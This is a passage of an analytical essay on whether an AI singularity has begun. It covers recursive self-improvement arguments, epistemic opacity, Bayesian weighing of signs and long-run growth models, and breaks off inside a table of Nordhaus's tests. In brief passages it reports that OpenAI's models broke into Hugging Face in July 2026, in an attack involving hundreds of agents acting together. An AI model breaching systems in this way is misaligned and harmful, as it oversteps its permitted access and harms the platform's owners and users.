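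Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, although the number of transistors in the best chips grew by that factor, from 3,500 to 114 billion.

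Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating its original version therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers recognised that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works has a logarithmic version on which the argument fails. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, so it doesn't undermine the whole survey.

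Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity to produce a measure that had grown exponentially, and wrote that no plausible one existed. METR offered a candidate in 2025, when it estimated that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Thorstad could fairly question whether task length measures intelligence, but it is no longer true that every available measure shows linear progress.

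### Physical and economic limits

Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and infinite intelligence, but he claims that human thought is nowhere near the limit. This is easy to support for speed, because nerve impulses travel at about 100 metres a second at most, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster. It is harder to support for intelligence, because nobody knows the upper limit. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to it. Walsh is more cautious and sees no reason to assume either that people are near the limit or that it lies far beyond them.

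Walsh adds that even very large increases in computing power barely help with some problems. If the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each item added to it, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. Other problems are undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. He concedes that AI mostly relies on approximate methods that work well enough in practice. The same mathematics applies to people, so it cannot show that machines will stop at the human level.

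Manufacturing may reach physical limits sooner. Thorstad reports that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, that packing them more tightly produces more heat than chips can safely handle, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. He therefore expected hardware progress to slow. So far, the supply of computing power for AI has kept growing quickly, partly because companies have bought many more chips. This growth undermines the inference that AI will run short of hardware once transistors stop shrinking. An economic limit remains, because spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

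In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky calls the mistake he sees in such arguments "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but no protective suit would save someone standing next to one. The reply works against the claim that the existence of a limit settles the question, but it doesn't help establish where the limit is.

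### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that the idea of a mind improving itself was mistaken. In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes and answers, Chollet describes intelligence as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He argues that improving the brain alone would achieve no more than speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. He says that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive a few days, and that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. In his view, civilisation as a whole, not any individual, will create superhuman AI, and a single such AI will be no more able than a single person to create something greater than itself.

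He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. On this view there is no general intelligence, only intelligence at particular problems. Yudkowsky answers that most of those possible problems come from worlds without any regularity, whereas the real world has a great deal. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

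(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two-thirds. It can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73%. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. None of these predictors does well in every conceivable world, but some do well in many more of the worlds that people might actually live in.

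On the environment, Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs experience, but denies that it needs a lot of experience or must gather it slowly. After three days of playing against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has learned. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and the rules settle who has won. Drug trials and power station construction have neither advantage, so Chollet's point about the environment still applies to them.

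*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts. This is a useful correction to discussions that consider brains in isolation. But an AI can use tools too, so the distinction doesn't show that machines would fall behind people in techne.

Chollet also draws on history, arguing that people with exceptionally high IQs have not taken over the world and that science has progressed at a roughly linear pace even though its results aid further research. Yudkowsky replies to the point about IQ that all human brains are similar in design, so differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. Similarly, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that humans couldn't. He largely accepts the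 point about science for recent decades but blames human institutions, a speculative explanation. He cites world economic output as a counterexample to Chollet's broader claim that self-reinforcing systems never grow exponentially in practice.

Chollet's description of AI is more out of date than his account of the environment. In 2017 he wrote that AI systems were extremely specialised, each confined to a task such as playing Go or sorting images. A single model can now draft contracts, write software and explain a diagnosis. Chollet also designed ARC-AGI-1, a test of how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In a post that Simon Willison lists under 2025, he calls it the most basic possible test of this ability and takes a pass as evidence that a system has at least some of it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

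### Whether fixed weights matter

*Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, raised a newer objection in response to Altman's declaration that July. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set during training and then leave unchanged. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month, they learned nothing from it, because their weights stayed the same. To make a model smarter, Riemer and Peter write, a company needs another training run, with new data curated by people, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. They conclude that today's AI cannot improve itself, and so lacks one of the two features that define a singularity.

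Fixed weights rule out a single system growing more intelligent as it runs, but neither Good nor Chalmers relied on that kind of self-improvement. In Chalmers's argument, each system creates the next, so the argument can hold even if no system changes after its training ends. It depends on how much of the work of creating its successor an AI can do.

AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models generate training data and write code for the software around them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describe systems that revise their own outputs, adapt their own harnesses while in use, train on data they have generated and increasingly conduct AI research. One of Walsh's premises is therefore out of date. He observed in 2016 that deep-learning algorithms had not improved themselves and that every advance had come from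 human effort. His distinction between being good at a task and being good at improving one's ability to learn still holds.

Riemer and Peter's remaining point is that people start every one of these loops. That is a reason to deny that self-improvement is full, and it gives people a chance to stop them, but it doesn't limit how much better the next model will be. The more important effect of fixed weights is to slow progress, because each generation has to wait for a training run.

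### Whether "surpass" needs a ladder

Riemer and Peter also object to the idea that machines could "surpass" people. AI outperforms nearly everyone at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to rank AI and people on a single scale. Massimo Pigliucci raised a similar objection earlier, after hearing Chalmers present his argument in a talk. In a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but the definitions assume that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems.

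Chalmers anticipated this and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs two specific abilities, which he calls *G* and *H*. *G*, which might be programming, must be an ability that people can improve on, and systems with more *G* must be proportionately better at creating systems with *G*. The calculation above then works with *G* in place of *I*. *H* must be an ability that people care about for its own sake, such as skill at science, and it must rise when *G* rises far enough.

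So "surpass" can mean that a machine does better than people at the tasks involved in producing more capable AI. Its failure at a child's puzzle then matters only if AI research depends on the ability the puzzle tests. This definition is easier to check than Good's, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity, and Riemer and Peter's objection does not refute it.

Treating intelligence as more than one quantity weakens the conclusion, because an explosion in *G* is then not guaranteed to improve other abilities. Chalmers regards the strength of the correlations between *G* and those abilities as an open question, but suspects that there are enough of them to make an explosion interesting. He raises the possibility that a system could be poor at *H* but good at designing systems that have it. If the correlations are weak, the explosion could be confined to AI research and leave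 human affairs much as before, which would not be a singularity in von Neumann's sense.

A list of tasks also has to be complete, because if AI surpasses people at 19 of the 20 tasks needed to make a better model, the twentieth still limits how fast models improve.

### What the "self" refers to

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) thinks the missing tasks are those that require judgement. He asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is, and quotes Chen and colleagues' remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". The system needs some way to determine whether a change was an improvement. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics, developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers. Salvaggio credits this technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable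 rewards, with many of the recent gains in those fields, but doubts it will produce the other abilities AI would need to drive its own exponential improvement.

Salvaggio's best evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and had the human researchers grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He argues that several copies of one model, left alone, repeat one another until the signal turns into noise. The study covered only two cases, however, and he accepts that a system with more varied inputs is possible.

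Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not overtake people at reasoning or scientific investigation as quickly as AlphaGo Zero had at Go. One limit of this comparison is that science usually lacks the perfect signal of success that Go provides. AI research falls in between, because a computer can measure whether new code trains a model faster but can't as easily measure whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

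Salvaggio's question also has more than one reasonable answer, and people often disagree about whether self-improvement has begun because they have different answers in mind. If the "self" is a single model with fixed weights, self-improvement isn't happening. If it is a company with its staff, models and chips, self-improvement has been going on for years, much as Chollet said of civilisation, and the term doesn't describe anything new. In Good's mechanism, the "self" is a line of models, each producing the next. How far that line is improving itself depends on how much of the work people still do.

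### Whether anyone would stop it

Chalmers thought that if a singularity failed to come, the most likely reason would be motivational. People might choose not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems might decline to create successors. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, addresses the last possibility and questions the usual assumption that a capable system with goals would try to make itself more capable. For today's models, the motives of the companies that develop them matter most. Riemer and Peter stress that the models act on goals people give them, and a developer can assign the goal of building a better model.

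Competition between countries makes it harder for governments to prevent a singularity. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not block AI+ over the risk of an intelligence explosion, because a foreign power might then build it first. He thought a ban could work for a time but doubted it would last indefinitely. A single AI+ that strongly valued creating better successors might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, though other AI+ systems, if they already existed, might be able to stop it.

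## How a singularity could be declared wrongly or missed

People are more likely to declare a singularity wrongly, or to miss one, when they define it by what people can understand instead of by what machines are doing.

### The false-alarm argument

Popular accounts, such as Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, often define a singularity by what people can no longer predict or control. Definitions of this kind are open to the following argument:

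1. A singularity is the point at which people can no longer predict or understand what technology does.
2. People already use AI systems that they cannot explain or predict in detail.
3. These systems are hard to understand for reasons, such as their size or their owners' secrecy, that involve neither superintelligence nor runaway self-improvement.
4. So technology can satisfy the definition without superintelligence or runaway self-improvement.

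A false alarm happens when someone uses this loose definition to show that the singularity has arrived, then draws conclusions that only a stricter definition, such as Good's, would support.

The second premise is easy to defend. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that developers can often build a system that performs a task, such as predicting text, long before they understand how it does so.

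Few specialists would accept the first premise as it stands. Thorstad, like Eden, requires accelerating growth. In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, defines a singularity as the point where AI is so capable, and advancing so fast, that it transforms civilisation in ways people cannot control or predict. He doesn't believe AI has reached that point. His definition includes unpredictability, but only when it results from AI's capability and rate of progress. The false-alarm argument therefore works only against people who infer a singularity from incomprehension alone.

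People could mistake an unpredictable machine for a superintelligent one. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues, much as the Event Horizon school does, that nobody can fully predict a mind cleverer than their own, so a superintelligence must be at least partly unpredictable. But an unpredictable machine need not be superintelligent, as his own examples show. Deep Blue's developers didn't know which moves it would make, though it could only play chess. He also quotes the suggestion that an AI less competent than a person might be unpredictable because it searches among options that people handle badly.

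### Opacity depends on the observer

Philosophers call this kind of incomprehensibility *epistemic opacity*. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives the definition that discussions usually start from. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. A claim that AI has become incomprehensible therefore needs to specify to whom and at what time.

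*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which takes most of its examples from the military, draws a similar distinction. Some systems are understandable in principle but opaque in practice to a soldier who lacks the training to question them. Others are opaque in principle, even to their developers.

AI can also become more opaque without changing, if people lose the expertise to evaluate it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that a society without a community of mathematicians would have fewer people able to notice that a proof was incomplete, or that apparent intelligence hid a failure of understanding. If enough expertise disappeared, today's AI would satisfy the first premise of the false-alarm argument without having improved.

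Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which involve too many steps for any person to examine and justify them all. He dates the change to the mid-1940s, when electronic computers first ran Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by repeated random sampling. If essential opacity were enough for a singularity, the singularity would have begun then, more than ten years before Ulam published von Neumann's remark.

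Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. If a climate simulation is treated as a few large calculations, a scientist can know the result of each, so it isn't opaque. If it is treated as billions of single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also argues that opacity comes in degrees. This seems right, and it creates a further problem for defining a singularity by incomprehension, because there is no natural threshold at which to declare one.

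### Complexity, interaction and secrecy

Some of AI's opacity comes from complexity inside the model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends Humphreys's idea from simulations to deep neural networks, whose structure and learning process are both too complicated for people to follow. *Practical Judgment* adds that people may not know which parts of a trained system come directly from human instructions, which follow logically from them, and which it learned from data. A network that only sorts photographs can be opaque in this way, so such opacity is poor evidence of superintelligence.

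Opacity can also come from interactions among many systems. Humphreys describes simulations in which many agents each follow their own rules, and patterns emerge that nobody could have found without running the simulation. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Turbulence and temperature would be hard to recognise in its huge output. Similarly, engineers could understand a single AI agent thoroughly and still fail to foresee what hundreds of them would do together. *Is This the Singularity?* recounts a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in which hundreds of agents acted together.

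Secrecy, by contrast, makes a system opaque only to outsiders. The same essay mentions OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's staff could examine the model and its training records, but outside mathematicians could judge only what the company chose to publish.

An observer who finds AI incomprehensible should therefore ask why. A company could end its secrecy by opening its records, but its models would be just as complex, and the records might not explain how the models behave in groups. If secrecy is the main obstacle to understanding, the observer's confusion is weak evidence about the technology.

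### How much a sign should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a puzzling event should raise the probability that a singularity has begun. Let *p* be the probability before the event, *h* the chance of seeing such an event if a singularity has begun, and *f* the chance of seeing it if none has. The new probability is

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. They start from a probability of 5% and compare a common sign, such as AI behaviour that its developers can't explain, with a rare one.

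| | Seen if a singularity has begun (*h*) | Seen if none has (*f*) | Probability if seen | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sign | 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Rare sign | 80% | 2% | 68% | 1.1% |

Suppose 500 of 10,000 worlds contain a singularity. The common sign appears in 475 of those 500 and in 5,700 of the other 9,500, so only about 8% of the worlds with that sign (475 of 6,175) contain a singularity. The rare sign appears in 400 of the singularity worlds and 190 of the others, so about 68% of the worlds with that sign (400 of 590) contain a singularity.

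The common sign accompanies a singularity more reliably than the rare one does, but seeing it is weak evidence because most worlds without a singularity have it too. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*, which is about 1.6 for the common sign and 40 for the rare one. If the starting probability is 5%, a ratio of 19 raises it to 50% and a ratio of 171 raises it to 90%. Not seeing the common sign would be more informative than seeing it, because the probability would fall to less than 1%.

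Several weak signs could add up to a strong case for a singularity if they were independent. Ten common signs would then raise its probability from 5% to about 84%. But puzzling events in AI are rarely independent. If ten of them all happened because companies had started to use opaque agents widely, the tenth would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

The result also depends on the starting probability. After seeing the rare sign, someone who began at 1% should move to about 29%, and someone who began at 20% should move to about 91%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether a singularity has begun.

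### What a good sign would look like

A sign of a singularity is useful only if ordinary causes, such as extra money, more chips or publicity, rarely produce it. Observers also need to specify the sign in advance. If they pick the most surprising event afterwards, they will nearly always find a "sign", even without a singularity.

Kendiukhov suggests looking for growth that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. If AI starts to speed up its own development before it matches human abilities, the bend should also begin to appear before that point.

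New investment could also make progress accelerate. A better sign of a singularity would be acceleration that continues while the number of researchers and chips stays constant, which is close to what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. This would seldom happen without strong feedback. But companies keep adding researchers and chips, so observers might never see this sign clearly even if a singularity had begun.

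People may also be able to recognise a superior intelligence without understanding it. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's observation that intelligence combines unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes. A spectator who couldn't guess Deep Blue's next move could still have predicted that it would beat an amateur. Random moves would have been just as hard to guess, but they would have lost. Yampolskiy also quotes contributors to Arbital, an online reference work, who imagine finding a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, people could infer that the cables were there to carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

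By this reasoning, observers should look for repeated success at difficult goals by routes that experts did not foresee. Efficient design alone is weaker evidence than the alien machine example suggests, because evolution produced eyes and wings without a designer. Even a machine clearly superior to people would establish only Kendiukhov's weak singularity, because it might have stopped improving.

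### How people could miss a singularity

Nick Bostrom thinks it may be impossible to know exactly when a singularity has begun. In remarks to Business Insider, reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to falling into a black hole. A person can cross the event horizon, and lose any chance of returning, while everything seems the same as before. A short post, *The event horizon is near*, adds that the horizon always appears further down to the person falling. People might therefore still be expecting the point of no return after they had passed it.

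The comparison with a black hole's horizon suits definitions based on irreversibility, because whether people can still turn back may become clear only later. It suits Good's mechanism less well, since a laboratory can record how fast its research is going and how much of it AI does. Even in physics, someone who knew the black hole's mass could calculate when they would cross the horizon. Growth models might eventually allow a similar calculation for AI, but present estimates of the returns to research are too uncertain.

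A gradual singularity would be especially easy to miss. In a 2025 blog post quoted by TechRadar, Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". Fortune (2026) contrasts his view, in which the change starts while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, with Kurzweil's, in which the break is unmistakable. Anyone who waits for such a break might dismiss a gradual singularity. Altman's view also makes false alarms more likely because, as Fortune notes, it allows people to treat each new AI capability as another sign.

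The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that seeming to be at a critical point is bad evidence of being at one, because an exponential curve gives that impression everywhere. People are therefore about equally likely to feel that they are at a turning point whether or not a singularity has begun, so the feeling shouldn't change a 5% estimate that one has. If growth is hyperbolic, observers could see the doubling time fall repeatedly while the singularity was under way, so Seth goes too far in concluding that people will be able to identify one only in hindsight.

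People could also miss a singularity by ceasing to call a task intelligent once a machine can do it, a habit known as the *AI effect*. Someone who did this with every task would see no progress, however capable AI became. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether people regard behaviour as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing they are observing. Seth calls the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, "a bit of a moving benchmark" because what it takes to convince people changes.

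People are sometimes right to discount a milestone. Many thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. To distinguish a fair revision from an excuse, people need to write down beforehand what a test is meant to show. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did something like this with a list of ten tasks that AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays. Their list guards reasonably well against the AI effect in arguments about AGI, but an AI might not need to be able to write screenplays to start an intelligence explosion.

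Finally, the public may not see the most advanced models. Suppose that a company's best model doubles in capability every six months, and that the public sees each advance three months later. If the delay grows to nine months over a year, the public will see one doubling while the company sees two. If the company then cuts the delay back to three months over the next six months, the public will see two doublings in that time. Progress will seem to slow and then surge, although its pace inside the company never changed. A growing delay could also hide a real acceleration.

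### Counterarguments

One reply is that a real singularity would have unmistakable effects, and Marcus uses their absence as evidence that none has happened. The Week quotes him as saying that the promised age of abundance has not arrived, and that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI later quietly rehire people. This is good evidence against a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, which requires a transformation of human life, but weaker evidence against the early stages of Good's mechanism. In the earlier example with r = 2, software quality becomes infinite after 41 months but has only quadrupled by the halfway point, so there might be little time left to respond once the effects were unmistakable.

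Markets and bureaucracies raise a different doubt, because they are opaque too, yet investors who can't explain a fall in share prices don't conclude that the stock exchange has become superintelligent. Humphreys notes that large scientific projects also divide their work so that no single person understands all of it, though he thinks that opacity in computing has very different sources. These examples support the premise of the false-alarm argument that opacity is not enough for a singularity, but they also show that opacity alone rarely persuades people that one has begun. AI differs in that people have heard for decades that it might lead to a singularity, so they already think one more likely. It also talks like a person, and experiments have tested how that affects people's judgement.

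Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, could remove some of the confusion. But people may be able to read a description of a model without understanding it. Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of converting a neural network into a huge decision tree of "if" statements, in which people could read every line but no one could grasp the whole. People can sometimes manage without grasping the whole. Beisbart discusses the proof that four colours are enough for any map, which relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, too many for anyone to check by hand. On one view, the mathematicians still surveyed every case, using the computer as their tool. A bigger worry is that interpretability will fall behind because, as Carlsmith points out, companies don't need it to train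 larger models.

Audits are more promising for this question, because Good's mechanism concerns who designs the next model and how fast the models improve. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement and that people still selected the research goals. An auditor with access to a company's records could check such a claim without being able to explain any of the model's answers. Auditing one company would not be enough if the feedback runs through several, as Burtsev's model allows.

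A more practical objection is that the label "singularity" matters less than the risks people can measure. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, whom The Week also quotes, wants businesses to know what their AI systems can do without supervision, and what evidence would show that autonomy was growing faster than their controls. They can learn this without deciding whether a singularity has begun. The label can also distract from ordinary faults. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI had not properly isolated its models. If he is right, the remedy is better network security, which people might neglect if they thought the attack marked the emergence of a superintelligence.

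This objection is correct for most immediate decisions, but a list of current risks doesn't show how long the measurements will remain valid. A safety test from January is still a fair guide in March if capabilities double once a year, but it is out of date by then if they double every few weeks. Governments therefore need to know how fast AI is improving and whether the pace is rising, whatever they call it.

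## Long-run statistics on population, technology and output

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population that becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. As *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* recounts, they put the date in the title of their paper in *Science*. The formula was

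N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This hyperbola matched 24 estimates of past population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also suggested why human populations might behave differently from those of most species, in which crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and so grow faster. When the paper came out, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed the conditions for such growth: no large disaster such as nuclear war, a cooperative world society, and technology that supplied unlimited food.

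The table compares the formula with rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

Five weeks before the singularity, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion people.

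### Why the population formula failed

For more than thirty years, the formula seemed to work. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", correctly reported that population was ahead of the prediction. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994, about halfway from 1960 to the predicted date. By then, however, population growth had long since stopped accelerating. It peaked at just over 2% a year in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994, when the formula required 3%. The total stayed on schedule only because it had run ahead earlier. The failure became visible in the total around 2000, some twenty years after it could have been seen in the growth rate.

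*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the lack of any term for finite resources. That is a reasonable criticism of the equation, but population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer and healthier (the demographic transition), not because they ran out of food. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this transition to explain the wider economic record. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Once richer families stopped having more children, higher output no longer led to more people. If AI could do the work of people, extra output could again pay for extra workers, and growth might start accelerating again.

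The formula's failure shows that a good fit over nearly two thousand years is little evidence of whether the cause of the growth will persist. It is not evidence that hyperbolic growth is impossible. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of about five and a half years either way, but that margin assumed the equation was right and allowed only for scatter in the data. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with its singularity at about 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well, so even the date was less certain than it looked.

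A simple check in 1960 could have shown that the curve had to fail well before 2026. The fastest-growing human populations on record increase by about 4% a year through births, and the formula requires faster growth than that from 2002 onwards. A forecast of hyperbolic growth in AI needs a similar check of how fast its slowest step can go.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart in *The Singularity Is Near* plots milestones instead of population, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with ever shorter gaps between events, and Kurzweil took this as evidence that evolution and technology belong to a single accelerating process.

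One objection is that Kurzweil chose the events himself. Recent history is better documented and more familiar, so a list is likely to count the telephone and the computer separately while treating hundreds of millions of years of early life as one or two steps. He responded with a second chart combining 15 lists by other people, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This reduces the risk that he picked events to suit his argument, but everyone who makes such a list knows the distant past in less detail than the recent past.

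Theodore Modis, who had compiled the lists, thought the milestones fitted his S-shaped curve and that its steepest part was already close. The early part of such a curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so the same data supported forecasts of both runaway change and a slowdown.

Another problem is that, on Kurzweil's axes, any list of events that thins out evenly with age will seem to show a singularity in the present, whenever the list is made. Suppose someone lists events from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years, which form a straight line on these axes. If the line continued, infinitely many milestones would have to fit in before the day the chart was drawn. A scholar in 1500 who remembered events in the same pattern would have drawn the same line, and the singularity would have seemed to fall in 1500.

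Kurzweil based his date for the singularity, 2045, on a projection of computing power, not on this chart. Computing power has been measured, but the milestones can't corroborate his projection of it.

### Explosive growth as a criterion

Economic output is a better quantity to track, because statisticians measure it by rules that don't depend on which inventions seem important. Davidson defines *explosive growth* as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world. At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years, compared with about every 23 years at the recent rate of about 3%.

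He finds that growth in world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, but that output per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady pace for about 150 years. The long record makes explosive growth more plausible, while the recent one suggests that steady growth is normal for a modern economy. The recent data are much better. Estimates of output before about 1800 depend heavily on estimates of population, so they are not independent evidence that growth was hyperbolic.

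One advantage of explosive growth as a criterion for a singularity is that people can apply it without understanding any AI system. But the growth must occur across the world, or at least in a large and varied economy, because a single industry can cause it in a small one. Guyana's output, for example, grew by more than 60% in 2022 because it had begun to produce oil. The growth should also last several years, since an economy can grow very fast while recovering from a war or a lockdown.

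Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes a forecast of explosive growth by the economist Arnold Kling, who wrote more than two decades ago that the debts people worried about would look like "a molehill by 2040". It notes that more than half the time from 2005 to 2040 has passed, and asks whether the forecast feels true. The lack of a boom so far counts against Kling's forecast, but only weakly if growth is hyperbolic, because most of the increase would still be to come.

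Most economists do not expect explosive growth. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey of about 560 people, including economists, AI company employees and forecasters with good records, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the economists predicted growth far below 30% even if AI progressed rapidly. The researchers suggested that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

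### Nordhaus's model

Growth of 30% a year would be hard to miss, but it would come too late to serve as a warning. The economist William Nordhaus looked for quantities that should start to change earlier. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), a revision of his 2015 paper, defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

His model has two inputs: labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. Cheap computing does not guarantee fast growth, because most production also needs people, energy and materials. What matters is how easily firms can replace those inputs with information capital. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms raise the ratio of capital to labour by σ%. When each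 input earns what it adds to output,

capital income / labour income = c · (effective capital / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where *c* is a constant and effective capital counts improvements in quality as well as quantity.

Suppose capital starts with 35% of income and effective capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 1.25, capital's share rises to about 46%. If σ is 0.8, it falls to about 23%, because labour has become the bottleneck and most of the gain goes to workers. When σ is above 1, the economy depends more and more on its fastest-improving input, and growth accelerates because the economy also produces that input. When σ is below 1, further improvements in computing eventually make almost no difference.

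Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25, a constant labour force and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital. The mechanism differs from Good's because the rate of invention never changes. Growth accelerates only because the fast-improving input accounts for a growing share of the economy.

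He also considered a route through consumer spending. If people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, the economy as a whole would grow faster, though this alone could not produce a singularity. American spending on up to 90 types of goods and services since 1929 showed the opposite tendency, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1% a year.

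### His six tests

The other tests concern production. Nordhaus applied them to American data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | Why it matters | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is σ above 1? | Otherwise labour holds back growth | About 1.08 for 1948–2014, but 0.66 if the estimate allows for a steady bias in technology | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Faster growth is the main prediction | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
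| Is capital's share of income rising? | It should approach 100% | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Is capital growing faster than output? | Effective capital should pile up ever faster | The ratio of capital to output fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
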